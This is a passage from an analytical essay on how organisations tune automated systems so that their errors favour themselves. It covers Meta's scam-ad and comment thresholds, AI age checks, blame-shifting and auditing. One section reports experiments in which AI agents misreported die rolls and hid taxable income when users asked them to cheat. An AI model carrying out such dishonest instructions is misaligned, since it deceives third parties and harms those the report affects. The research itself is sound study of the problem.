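| $8 | Suspect wins and pays $8 | Honest advertiser wins and pays $7 |

In the first auction, the user still sees the suspected scam and Meta earns an extra $3. In the second, the penalty protects the user and costs Meta $1. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the policy aimed to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the policy didn't make money overall. But Meta did earn more from each suspected scam it kept showing.

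### What a 95% threshold implies

The threshold formula from the first section can be run backwards. If c_FP is the cost of wrongly banning an honest advertiser and c_FN the cost of missing a fraudster, then

c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) = 0.95, so c_FP = 19 × c_FN.

A 95% threshold therefore implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster, assuming that the scores are calibrated and that Meta can only ban an advertiser or do nothing.

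Fairness to honest advertisers is a good reason for some caution. A small shop that finds its customers on Instagram could lose most of its sales while it appeals a mistaken ban. If Meta banned 100 advertisers with calibrated fraud scores of 90%, about ten of them would be honest.

But sparing those ten also lets 90 fraudsters keep advertising. If a wrongful ban costs an honest firm $20,000, the 19-to-1 ratio makes sense only if a missed fraudster does about $1,050 of damage in total. Someone selling fake trainers might do no more than that. At the other extreme, the FBI seized $214 million from the promoters of a single stock scam, who found their victims through Facebook and Instagram ads. The average damage per fraudster is unknown, but $1,050 seems very low because an advertiser can reach thousands of people.

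The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this means courts should convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%. Meta required more certainty than that before it stopped selling someone advertisements.

Meta's best defence is that it had milder options than a ban. A bank might delay a payment when it is 30% sure of fraud but close the account only when it is 95% sure. A high threshold for the harshest penalty is reasonable if milder measures deal with the less certain cases, so Meta's treatment of advertisers below 95% matters more than the threshold.

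Meta could have taken the milder step of making advertisers prove who they are. This takes an honest business little effort and gives Meta new information, so it can reduce both kinds of error. According to Reuters, Meta's staff believed that identity checks for every advertiser would reduce scams and that Meta could introduce them in any country in less than six weeks. They put the cost at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of Meta's revenue in lost sales to blocked advertisers. Meta chose a "reactive only" approach, under which it would check every advertiser only where the law required it.

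Stone said that identity checks were "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools. He has a point, since Meta's consultants found fraudsters in China using AI to forge documents. But the checks immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in Meta's tests in markets that required them.

Meta was also more lenient with big spenders. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" received more than 500 strikes and stayed open. Some difference is fair, because a large account runs more ads and will get more mistaken flags. Meta could have accounted for this by using the share of an account's ads that were flagged.

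### What the revenue limit adds

The best evidence of motive is a document from February 2025. According to Reuters, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

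Fairness to honest advertisers can't explain such a limit, because it counted the revenue Meta lost by blocking scam ads as well as by blocking harmless ads by mistake. A rule meant to protect honest advertisers would restrict how many of them Meta wrongly blocked. If the team had found a perfect way to identify scam ads that earned Meta $500 million, the limit would still have applied, even though no honest advertiser would have been blocked.

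It is hard to tell how tight the $135 million limit was, because it is unclear how Meta counted lost revenue and other teams also worked on scams. Higher-risk scam ads brought in about $3.5 billion every six months. If Meta counted all the revenue from blocked ads, the team could have blocked only 4% of that amount. But Meta can sell a blocked ad's space to the next bidder and lose only the difference in price. If Meta counted only that difference, and replacement ads recovered 90% of the revenue, the team could have blocked $1.35 billion of scam ads, or 39%.

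Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, according to another document, from November 2024. Its staff wrote in the document that the $3.5 billion Meta earned every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk" almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. The document also stated that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily agree to vet advertisers more strictly. Stone denied that this was company policy.

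This memo comes close to proving that Meta set its errors to favour itself. But it compares scam revenue with fines and doesn't mention the 95% threshold, so the reason for that number remains unknown. There is more evidence for a different claim, that Meta let a problem continue when it knew how to reduce it. In 2024 Meta calculated that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. After what a document called "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive), Meta told the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%.

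Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China. But Meta had already learned that stricter enforcement worked. In May 2025 an employee asked whether Meta would punish the big Chinese agencies behind many of the banned ads. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone replied that the numbers in that document weren't final and that Meta did remove many dozens of accounts.

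### Are falling complaints good evidence?

Stone called the documents "a selective view" and the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", because it had counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025.

The objection to the estimate is reasonable, but only Meta has the data to replace it. The number of ads removed doesn't show how many remain. User reports are better evidence because they come from people who saw the ads, but people may stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers who messaged people.

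Meta's response to regulators in Japan shows how a measure can improve faster than the thing it is supposed to measure. The regulators looked for scams by searching Meta's public Ad Library. Meta's staff ran similar searches and deleted the scams they found, until they found none for several days. Stone said that deleting an ad from the library also removes it from the platform, so users did benefit. But once Meta was removing scams from the results of those searches, the results were no longer a fair sample of its ads. A better test would have independent reviewers check a random sample of the ads people saw.

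### Lawsuits, regulators and identity checks

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters articles. Santa Clara County in California followed in May 2026. The Miami Herald's *California county sues Meta, alleging it made billions from scam ads* reports the county's claim that Meta limited enforcement that threatened its profits. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue over scam ads. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties, money for consumers and an order that Meta deal with the ads. Meta called the lawsuit "unfounded". All of these claims remain allegations.

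Private lawsuits against Meta have gone badly for the plaintiffs. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out one case in June. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that another judge dismissed a proposed class action the same month because federal securities law barred its state claims. That ruling doesn't settle whether Meta treated users properly. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a lawsuit over fake ads that used real financial advisers' faces. In August, Meta responded to that suit by invoking Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post.

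The greatest financial threat to Meta may come from Europe. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) criticizes Meta for not properly assessing the risk of scam ads or acting effectively against it. For example, it says Meta failed to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam ads. Meta "firmly" rejected the preliminary findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. That revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion in fines that Meta once expected.

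Taiwan has shown that a large enough penalty can change Meta's behaviour. It threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. If such an ad earns Meta $100, showing it loses money on average if the chance of a fine exceeds 1 in 1,800. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed all its profits in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to verify advertisers there. Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads fell by 96%, although it had also introduced other measures, including its own AI system to scan for scams. Part of the problem moved to other countries, where Meta's software showed the blocked ads more often.

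Meta has since gone further on its own. In March 2026 it announced that verified advertisers would supply 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% (Meta, 2026). It said the checks would cover the riskiest categories and leave out only low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. The target is a share of revenue rather than of advertisers, and a tenth of Meta's revenue is still about $20 billion a year. Whether the change works will depend on how well Meta identifies low-risk businesses.

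### Comments from the Palestinian territories

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta greatly lowered how certain its software had to be before hiding an Instagram comment. The Middle East Institute, a think tank, reports that Meta cut this threshold from 80% to 40% for comments from Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that a Meta manager gave the reason that hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories. Employees objected that this contradicted Meta's public promise to apply its rules equally around the world.

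The threshold formula gives a very different ratio for each setting.

| Decision | Certainty required | Implied cost of a wrongful action, compared with a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban an advertiser for fraud | 95% | 19 times as bad |
| Hide a comment, standard setting | 80% | 4 times as bad |
| Hide a comment, first change | 40% | Two-thirds as bad |
| Hide a comment, Palestinian territories | 25% | One-third as bad |

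Losing an advertising account is worse than losing a comment, so the threshold in the first row should be higher than the one in the second. The drop from 80% to 25% needs a different explanation, because the comments were of the same general kind.

Meta's reason for lowering the threshold was a surge in comments. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports a five- to tenfold increase in the region. A surge alone doesn't justify a lower threshold, because the formula depends on the harm from each mistake, not on the number of comments. But a surge can make the scores too low. Suppose that 2 of every 5 comments scored at 40% were hateful before the war, and that hateful comments then became six times as common while the number of harmless ones stayed the same. For every 3 harmless comments with that score, there would now be 12 hateful ones instead of 2, so 80%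 of comments scored at 40% would be hateful. A 40% threshold would then be as strict as the old 80% one.

By the same arithmetic, a 25% threshold would require a twelvefold increase in hateful comments, more than Ynetnews reports. The calculation also assumes harmless comments stayed the same. In a war, people mourning the dead use many of the same words as people celebrating the killing, which could raise the scores of harmless comments.

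If the scores were still calibrated, between 60% and 75% of the comments newly hidden by the final change broke no rule. Meta could reply that a call for violence does more harm during a war, and it may well be worth hiding three harmless comments to stop one such call. The argument for hiding comments that are merely hostile is weaker, especially when the people silenced may be describing what is happening to them.

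Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell also report that Meta's software performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic and sometimes had too little Hebrew data to work well. If the software can't separate hateful comments from harmless ones in a dialect, a lower threshold catches more of both. Palestinian users then have more harmless comments removed because of a weakness in Meta's software that better training data could have reduced.

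### Why a platform may remove too much

Meta has little to lose from hiding one harmless comment. The commenter pays nothing to use Instagram, may never notice that the comment is gone, and would find it hard to sue. But a hateful comment that stays up can lead to bad publicity and, in some countries, a fine. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to deal with illegal posts, but had no matching penalty for removing legal ones.

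This incentive has limits, because Meta makes money when people spend time on its platforms, and deleting everything doubtful would drive them away. Mistakes harm Meta least when they affect a small group with little influence over advertisers or governments.

Appeals do not always correct these mistakes. After Meta lowered its thresholds for removing violent and hateful posts from Israel and Gaza, its software removed an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The software then rejected the user's appeal, and no human reviewed either decision. Meta restored the video after the Oversight Board, a body it created to review its decisions, took up the case. The Board accepted that lower thresholds reduced the risk of missing harmful posts, but said they also made mistakes like this one more likely.

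In December 2023 Human Rights Watch published a review of 1,050 cases in which Meta had removed or restricted posts about the war. It judged that 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestinians, and it found more than 300 cases in which the user couldn't appeal. Human Rights Watch had asked the public for examples, so the collection can't show what share of all removals were wrong, or how often Meta wrongly removed posts supporting Israel. The posts came from more than 60 countries, so the special setting for Palestinian comments didn't cause most of these removals. Human Rights Watch blamed several wider problems, including Meta's rule against praising dangerous organizations.

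Meta later admitted that wrongful removals were common. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* in January 2025 that Meta had been removing millions of posts a day, and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. That would be hundreds of thousands a day. He said that Meta would require much more certainty before removing posts and wait for users to report less serious violations. The announcement came two weeks before Donald Trump, who had long accused Meta of censoring conservatives, returned to the presidency. Meta may have sincerely changed its mind, but wrongful removals had also become more damaging to the company.

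Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this rise partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes and partly to people sharing more of this content. These are Meta's own measurements, but they suggest that it had been removing a lot of harmless content to prevent a fairly small amount of harm. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how bad the additional violent posts were, which the percentage of views doesn't measure.

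Kaplan listed fraud and scams among the serious violations that Meta's automated systems would continue to target. The document with the 0.15% revenue limit dates from the following month.

### Treating uncertain users as children

OpenAI has openly chosen to err on the side of caution with ChatGPT. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would estimate users' ages from how they use the chatbot and treat them as under 18 when in doubt. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate is based on signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when someone is active. Users classified as minors face more restrictions on subjects such as sexual role play and self-harm. Adults can lift the restrictions by proving their age, for example with a selfie.

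The argument for this default is that one mistake does much more harm than the other. A conversation about suicide could put a vulnerable 14-year-old in danger, while an adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager is usually just inconvenienced. If missing a child is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, OpenAI should restrict anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a child. It would then be right to restrict 1,000 users with a calibrated score of 15%, even though about 850 of them would be adults and only 150 would be children.

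The main argument against it is that proving one's age means giving up some privacy. Altman acknowledged this and thought the tradeoff worthwhile. But in October 2025 the chat platform Discord said hackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had held to review age appeals. Some adults have no suitable document, or don't want a company to link their name to private conversations, so they may accept the restrictions without appealing.

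OpenAI benefits too, because a cautious default helps it answer accusations that it failed to protect children, while adults bear most of the inconvenience. But it announced the default in advance, and it has a reason to improve its estimates because annoyed adults can switch to another chatbot. It could help others judge the choice by publishing how many people it restricts and how many of them later prove they are adults.

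The same reasoning would support holding suspicious ads until the advertiser proves its identity. An honest advertiser can usually clear up the doubt quickly, whereas someone who has lost her savings to a scam may never get them back. Yet according to Reuters, when Meta's software flagged ads bought through its biggest Chinese partners, Meta let them run until an employee reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. Meta called this "mistake prevention". Holding the ads would hurt some honest businesses, such as a shop promoting a weekend sale, and Meta could estimate how many by counting the held advertisers who later proved genuine.

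## Experiments on delegating dishonest choices to machines

The Meta manager who enforced "revenue guardrails" didn't have to tell anyone to leave scam ads running. Similarly, in many of the cases so far, the financial target is on record, but nobody has found an order to make harmful mistakes. Experiments can test whether people are more willing to ask for a profitable result than for the dishonesty needed to get it.

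### Four ways to report a die roll

The main evidence comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), a Nature paper reporting 13 experiments. The researchers began with a standard test of honesty. Participants watched die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one US cent for a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

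The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to one of four ways of reporting.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Own report | Entered each number personally | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told a machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Example data | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine: accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
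| General goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could also choose to do the task themselves. About half of those offered a machine used it, whichever method it came with, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

The 15% figure makes people look more dishonest than they were, because any dial setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating. If the steps were equal, moving the dial by one step would have added only about four cents. But the main results held when the researchers measured how much the reports were inflated instead of counting cheaters.

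### Why a vague goal is enough

To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write an instruction to lie, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". A participant who turns the dial towards profit gets the machine to lie while asking only for money, because the machine can't change the rolls and can only increase profit by misreporting them.

Köbis and colleagues explain this in terms of moral cost, the discomfort of seeing yourself, or being seen, as dishonest. They think a vague instruction reduces that discomfort. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Some participants may have taken the "maximize profit" option on the dial as a sign that profit was an acceptable aim, and so had no guilt to avoid. The researchers also asked about moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

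A company's goals are more ambiguous because it can usually meet them honestly. An insurer can cut its payments by catching fraud or by refusing valid claims, so a manager who asks for savings isn't necessarily asking for anything wrong. The AI system can still make errors that mostly favor the insurer, even if the manager doesn't want this.

Suppose an insurer tests two systems on 1,000 claims of $1,000 each, and both make 100 mistakes. System A wrongly refuses 50 claims and wrongly pays 50, so its total payments are correct. System B wrongly refuses 70 and wrongly pays 30, so it pays out $40,000 less. A manager who sees only accuracy and total payments will choose B. Nobody ordered the 20 extra wrongful refusals, and the manager's figures don't show them.

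In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw agents' past die-roll reports before choosing an agent. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people who delegated a decision about sharing money to another person tended to choose whoever would give the least away.

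### What the agents did when asked to cheat

Ordinary language lets people give the same instructions to a human and an AI. In the third Nature study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both. Participants described about a quarter of the instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to.

Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, depending on the task, although refusing cost them money. The AI agents, which ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in a tax task, where hiding income reduced a donation to the Red Cross.

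A general reminder about fairness and integrity made GPT-4 mostly honest in the die-roll task, but the other three models still usually cheated. The only message that worked on all four was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. A user who wants the cheating is unlikely to add that ban, and a developer can't write a separate one for every task.

Those models are now old, and newer ones differ widely in how often they cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026) placed seven models in teams of AI agents and recorded how often they cheated. When a teammate stayed silent, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time, and Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated. The set-up was too different from the Nature study's to show whether models have become more honest since then. But the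 results show that the choice of model can matter a great deal, so a deployer that compares models only by the savings they produce could end up with one that cheats.

Replacing staff with software may also remove people who would object. Some naviHealth employees reportedly argued for longer nursing-home stays, which an AI agent that follows whatever target it receives would not have done.

### From ten die rolls to a company

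Behaviour in the die-roll task predicts some misconduct outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. But that is misconduct by individuals, and participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the ten rolls. A manager at an insurer has more to gain and more to lose, and dishonesty there hurts patients rather than a research budget. Lawyers and colleagues may stop a bad plan, or they may spread the responsibility so widely that nobody feels it. It isn't obvious whether these differences make a company more or less honest than a participant alone at a computer.

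Another difference is how well people can predict what the machine will do. In a separate group, most people correctly predicted what a machine would do after training on each set of examples. A manager who buys a complicated claims system may honestly not know how it will reach a savings target. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people who suspect what a vague goal will produce than about people who have no idea.

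Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they acted through artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. A wrongful refusal is more like the die-roll task because it mostly hurts somebody else, whereas a selfish choice in the group game can hurt the person who makes it.

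The percentages from the Nature study shouldn't be applied to companies, but the effect of wording probably carries over to some extent. The seller of Colossus discouraged its consultants from using the word "savings", so at least one company cared how such a request sounded. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving some claims managers a savings goal, making others write explicit refusal rules, and having independent reviewers count each group's wrongful refusals.

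### Whether a machine reduces the blame

If delegating also protects people from blame, they have another reason to do it. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this with human delegates. Participants could divide money fairly, divide it unfairly, or leave the choice to someone else, and others could then punish them. Delegating did shift responsibility, and this was a strong motive for doing it.

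Delegating bad news can also backfire. In *Shifting Blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be divided. When blame could be shifted, people punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair division, partly because of how the spokesperson phrased it.

The best evidence on actual punishment when AI is involved comes from *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025). Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to charity. Some first read advice from a human or from GPT-4. Then 633 evaluators could each spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, with each point spent taking three from the decision-maker.

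Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing someone who chose selfishly without advice. They spent 4.33 if an AI had recommended the selfish choice and 4.35 if a human had. Following selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Ignoring advice to be generous increased the punishment, by similar amounts for AI and human advisers. Evaluators held selfish people more responsible when the advice came from an AI, but they didn't punish them more.

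Each evaluator judged every combination of advice and behaviour, which may have encouraged them to treat humans and machines consistently. They were also judging individuals, and people may judge companies differently. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company legally liable. The proposed reason is that people don't think machines have prejudiced motives. Outrage rose when participants learned that male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had created the algorithm, which suggests that evidence about the people behind a system can restore some of the blame.

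Other work by one of the same researchers contradicts that explanation. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing, so people's assumptions about machines evidently aren't fixed.

People may be too forgiving of unfavourable decisions made by AI. According to *For Me or Against Me*, they react less negatively to such a decision from an AI than from a human, because they think the AI is fairer. If this also made them less likely to appeal, an organization would profit more from wrongful refusals by software than from the same refusals by staff.

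### When blame moves to another person

A company's use of an algorithm can reduce anger at the company, but an employee who works with the algorithm may get more of the blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people across four studies to imagine a two-member team that had mishandled bank loans, for example by discriminating against applicants. It was unclear which member had caused the harm. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. They did this even when they imagined themselves as the human.

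Participants saw the AI as having less autonomy, which the researchers think explains the result. The four studies weren't preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to their analyses in advance, but the effect appeared in all of them.

Blame can also depend on who carries out the harmful act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used stories in which a human and an AI were both involved in hacking. In some versions, participants put more blame on whichever of them did the hacking. A company that lets software act on its own may therefore look less guilty than one whose employee carries out the act.

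In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI, then told them that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI at first. One juror's answers show how reassigning that blame can leave the victim worse off.

| | Victim | Company behind the AI | User | AI |
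|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took on the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three shares grew in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Compared with the second row, some of the AI's blame went to the victim or user in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. Compared with the third row, which is a stricter test, the figure is 27%. The lower figure is better evidence of a real shift, because the third row spreads the AI's share in proportion and so doesn't favour the company over anyone else.

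Even the 27% may include people who changed their minds. A comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list would show how many people do. The shift also wouldn't always help a deployer, since an insurer that uses another company's software could be in the user's position. For people harmed by one-sided error, a shift of blame to the victim is more worrying.

### Agency laundering

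Philosophers have a name for using a system to avoid answering for a decision. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, define "agency laundering" by five conditions, all of which must hold. Applied to an organization, they are:

1. The organization is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It makes sure that a system, person or process plays some part in causing the results.
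3. It presents that system as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so, it obscures how far its own actions caused the results.
5. It therefore fails to give a proper account of results for which it is responsible.

Delegating a decision isn't enough to count as agency laundering. A judge who mentions a risk score but gives independent reasons for a sentence has still explained the decision. Agency laundering also doesn't require a wrong outcome, so showing that an organization laundered its agency doesn't show that its system made one-sided errors.

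One example is the Houston school district, which used software called EVAAS to judge teachers by their students' test results. In the first three years, between 20% and 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective left under the district's plan to remove weak teachers. The first three conditions are easy to establish. The district was responsible for dismissals, gave the scores a role in them, and defended the scores as reliable.

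The fourth is more debatable, because the district openly used the scores. Rubel and colleagues reply that the district kept stressing how well EVAAS measured students' progress, which drew attention away from its decision to attribute that progress to teachers. Most studies find that teachers have only a small effect on such scores. A critic could still say that the district was using a bad measure openly.

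The argument is stronger for individual teachers who wanted to check their scores, which they could not do because the software was proprietary. The district also said that correcting one score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, and might change other teachers' results. The district had chosen this system, then used the expense of correcting its mistakes as a reason to leave them alone. This meets the fifth condition, because "the software rated you ineffective" doesn't properly explain a dismissal if nobody will check the rating. The government's claim that ChatGPT, and not DOGE, had classified the humanities grants by viewpoint was a similar attempt to shift responsibility for a choice from the user to the tool.

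### The moral crumple zone

An organization can also escape blame by letting it fall on an employee. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, people wrongly blame the nearest human operator, who had limited control over the automated system, and this protects the system's reputation. It can happen without anyone planning it, and it can start with early news reports.

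Elish's examples include the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but video showed her looking down just before the crash. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian correctly. The car's built-in emergency braking was also off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

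She is an imperfect example, because watching the road was her job and she could have braked. But Uber chose to rely on one person staying alert while the car drove itself for long stretches, which people are known to do badly. It was reasonable to blame her for looking away, but treating that as the whole explanation made her a crumple zone, because it left out the choices that made her attention the last safeguard.

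Not every operator ends up in this position. In the 1980s, a software fault caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. Months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, and the technicians largely escaped blame.

Whether a human reviewer is a crumple zone depends on how much control she really had, including whether she had enough time and information to disagree. If Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files, as a former colleague said, they had the authority to overturn a refusal but little chance to find a reason to. Calling each refusal the doctor's own decision would leave out Cigna's choice to build the process that way.

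## How to tell a chosen pattern of error from an honest one

A doctor who signs refusals without opening the files can't tell which refusals are wrong. An investigator can find out by having independent experts decide a sample of the claims again, including some that the insurer paid. Their answers show which side the insurer's errors favor, but proving that anybody intended this takes different evidence.

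### Counting errors in both directions

The experts should see only what was in each file on the day of the decision. They also need to review approvals, because if they review only refusals, they can find only mistakes that favour the insurer, and every system makes some of those.

Suppose the experts review 200 claims and disagree with the insurer about 20. The insurer refused 18 valid claims and paid 2 invalid ones. If each mistake were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 18 or more favouring the insurer would be (190 + 20 + 1)/2²⁰, or about 0.0002, which looks like strong evidence against the insurer. (There are 190 ways for exactly two mistakes to go against the insurer, 20 ways for one, and 1 way for none.)

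But a coin toss is the wrong comparison when most claims are valid. An insurer can only wrongly refuse a valid claim and only wrongly pay an invalid one. If 160 of the 200 claims are valid and the tool errs on 10% of each kind, it will make 16 wrongful refusals and 4 wrongful payments on average. Each mistake then has an 80% chance of favouring the insurer, and the chance of 18 or more is

190 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.21.

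About one in five tools that treat both kinds of claim alike would look this bad. The result depends heavily on the share of claims that are valid (the base rate).

| Share of claims that are valid | Chance that at least 18 of 20 mistakes favour the insurer, if the tool errs equally often on both kinds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0002 |
| 60% | 0.004 |
| 70% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.68 |

The auditor can use the experts' decisions to count the valid and invalid claims, then compare error rates instead of raw counts. Here the insurer refused 18 of 160 valid claims (11%) and paid 2 of 40 invalid ones (5%). With only 40 invalid claims, the 95% confidence interval for the second rate runs from under 1% to 17%, so the true rate could be higher than 11%. This sample is too small to show whether the errors favor the insurer or the claimants.

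When insurers approve more than 90% of requests, as in Medicare Advantage, a random sample of 200 would contain fewer than 20 refusals. The auditor can sample refusals and approvals separately, but must then scale each sample's results to the total number of refusals or approvals.

| Decision | Total | Reviewed | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 200 |
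| Paid | 9,000 | 200 | 10 | 450 |

In the sample, mistakes favour the insurer by four to one, but when the results are scaled up to all claims, most mistakes favour claimants. The insurer wrongly refused about 2% of valid claims (200 of 8,750) and wrongly paid 36% of invalid ones (450 of 1,250). An auditor who published the raw count would wrongly accuse the insurer of making most of its mistakes in its own favour.

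Experts also make mistakes, which can make a tool seem to favor one side when it doesn't. If a tool decided 160 valid and 40 invalid claims perfectly and the experts misjudged 5% of each, they would report 8 wrongful payments and 2 wrongful refusals. Having two experts decide each file separately gives the auditor some idea of how reliable the experts are.

The auditor should add up the money involved as well as the number of mistakes, since two wrongful payments of $5,000 cost an insurer $10,000, while 18 wrongful refusals of $200 save it only $3,600. Equal error rates on valid and invalid claims may still favour the insurer if wrongful refusals do much more damage than wrongful payments.

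Despite these complications, a two-sided count is the best place to start, but such counts are rare. The regulators who examined Allstate dropped the file review that could have produced one.

### Working back from errors to costs

Economists have a similar problem with forecasters whose errors lean one way. The forecaster may be bad at the job, or may mind one kind of error more than the other. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, assume that the forecaster is rational and work out how much more the forecaster would have to mind one kind of error for the forecasts to be a sensible choice.

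Take software that forecasts how many days a patient will need in a nursing home. Suppose each day by which the forecast is too short costs the forecaster *a*, and each day by which it is too long costs *b*. Lengthening the forecast slightly saves *a* per day if the patient turns out to need longer, and costs *b* per day if she doesn't. The best forecast is the one at which these balance:

*a* × P(need is longer than forecast) = *b* × P(need is shorter than forecast).

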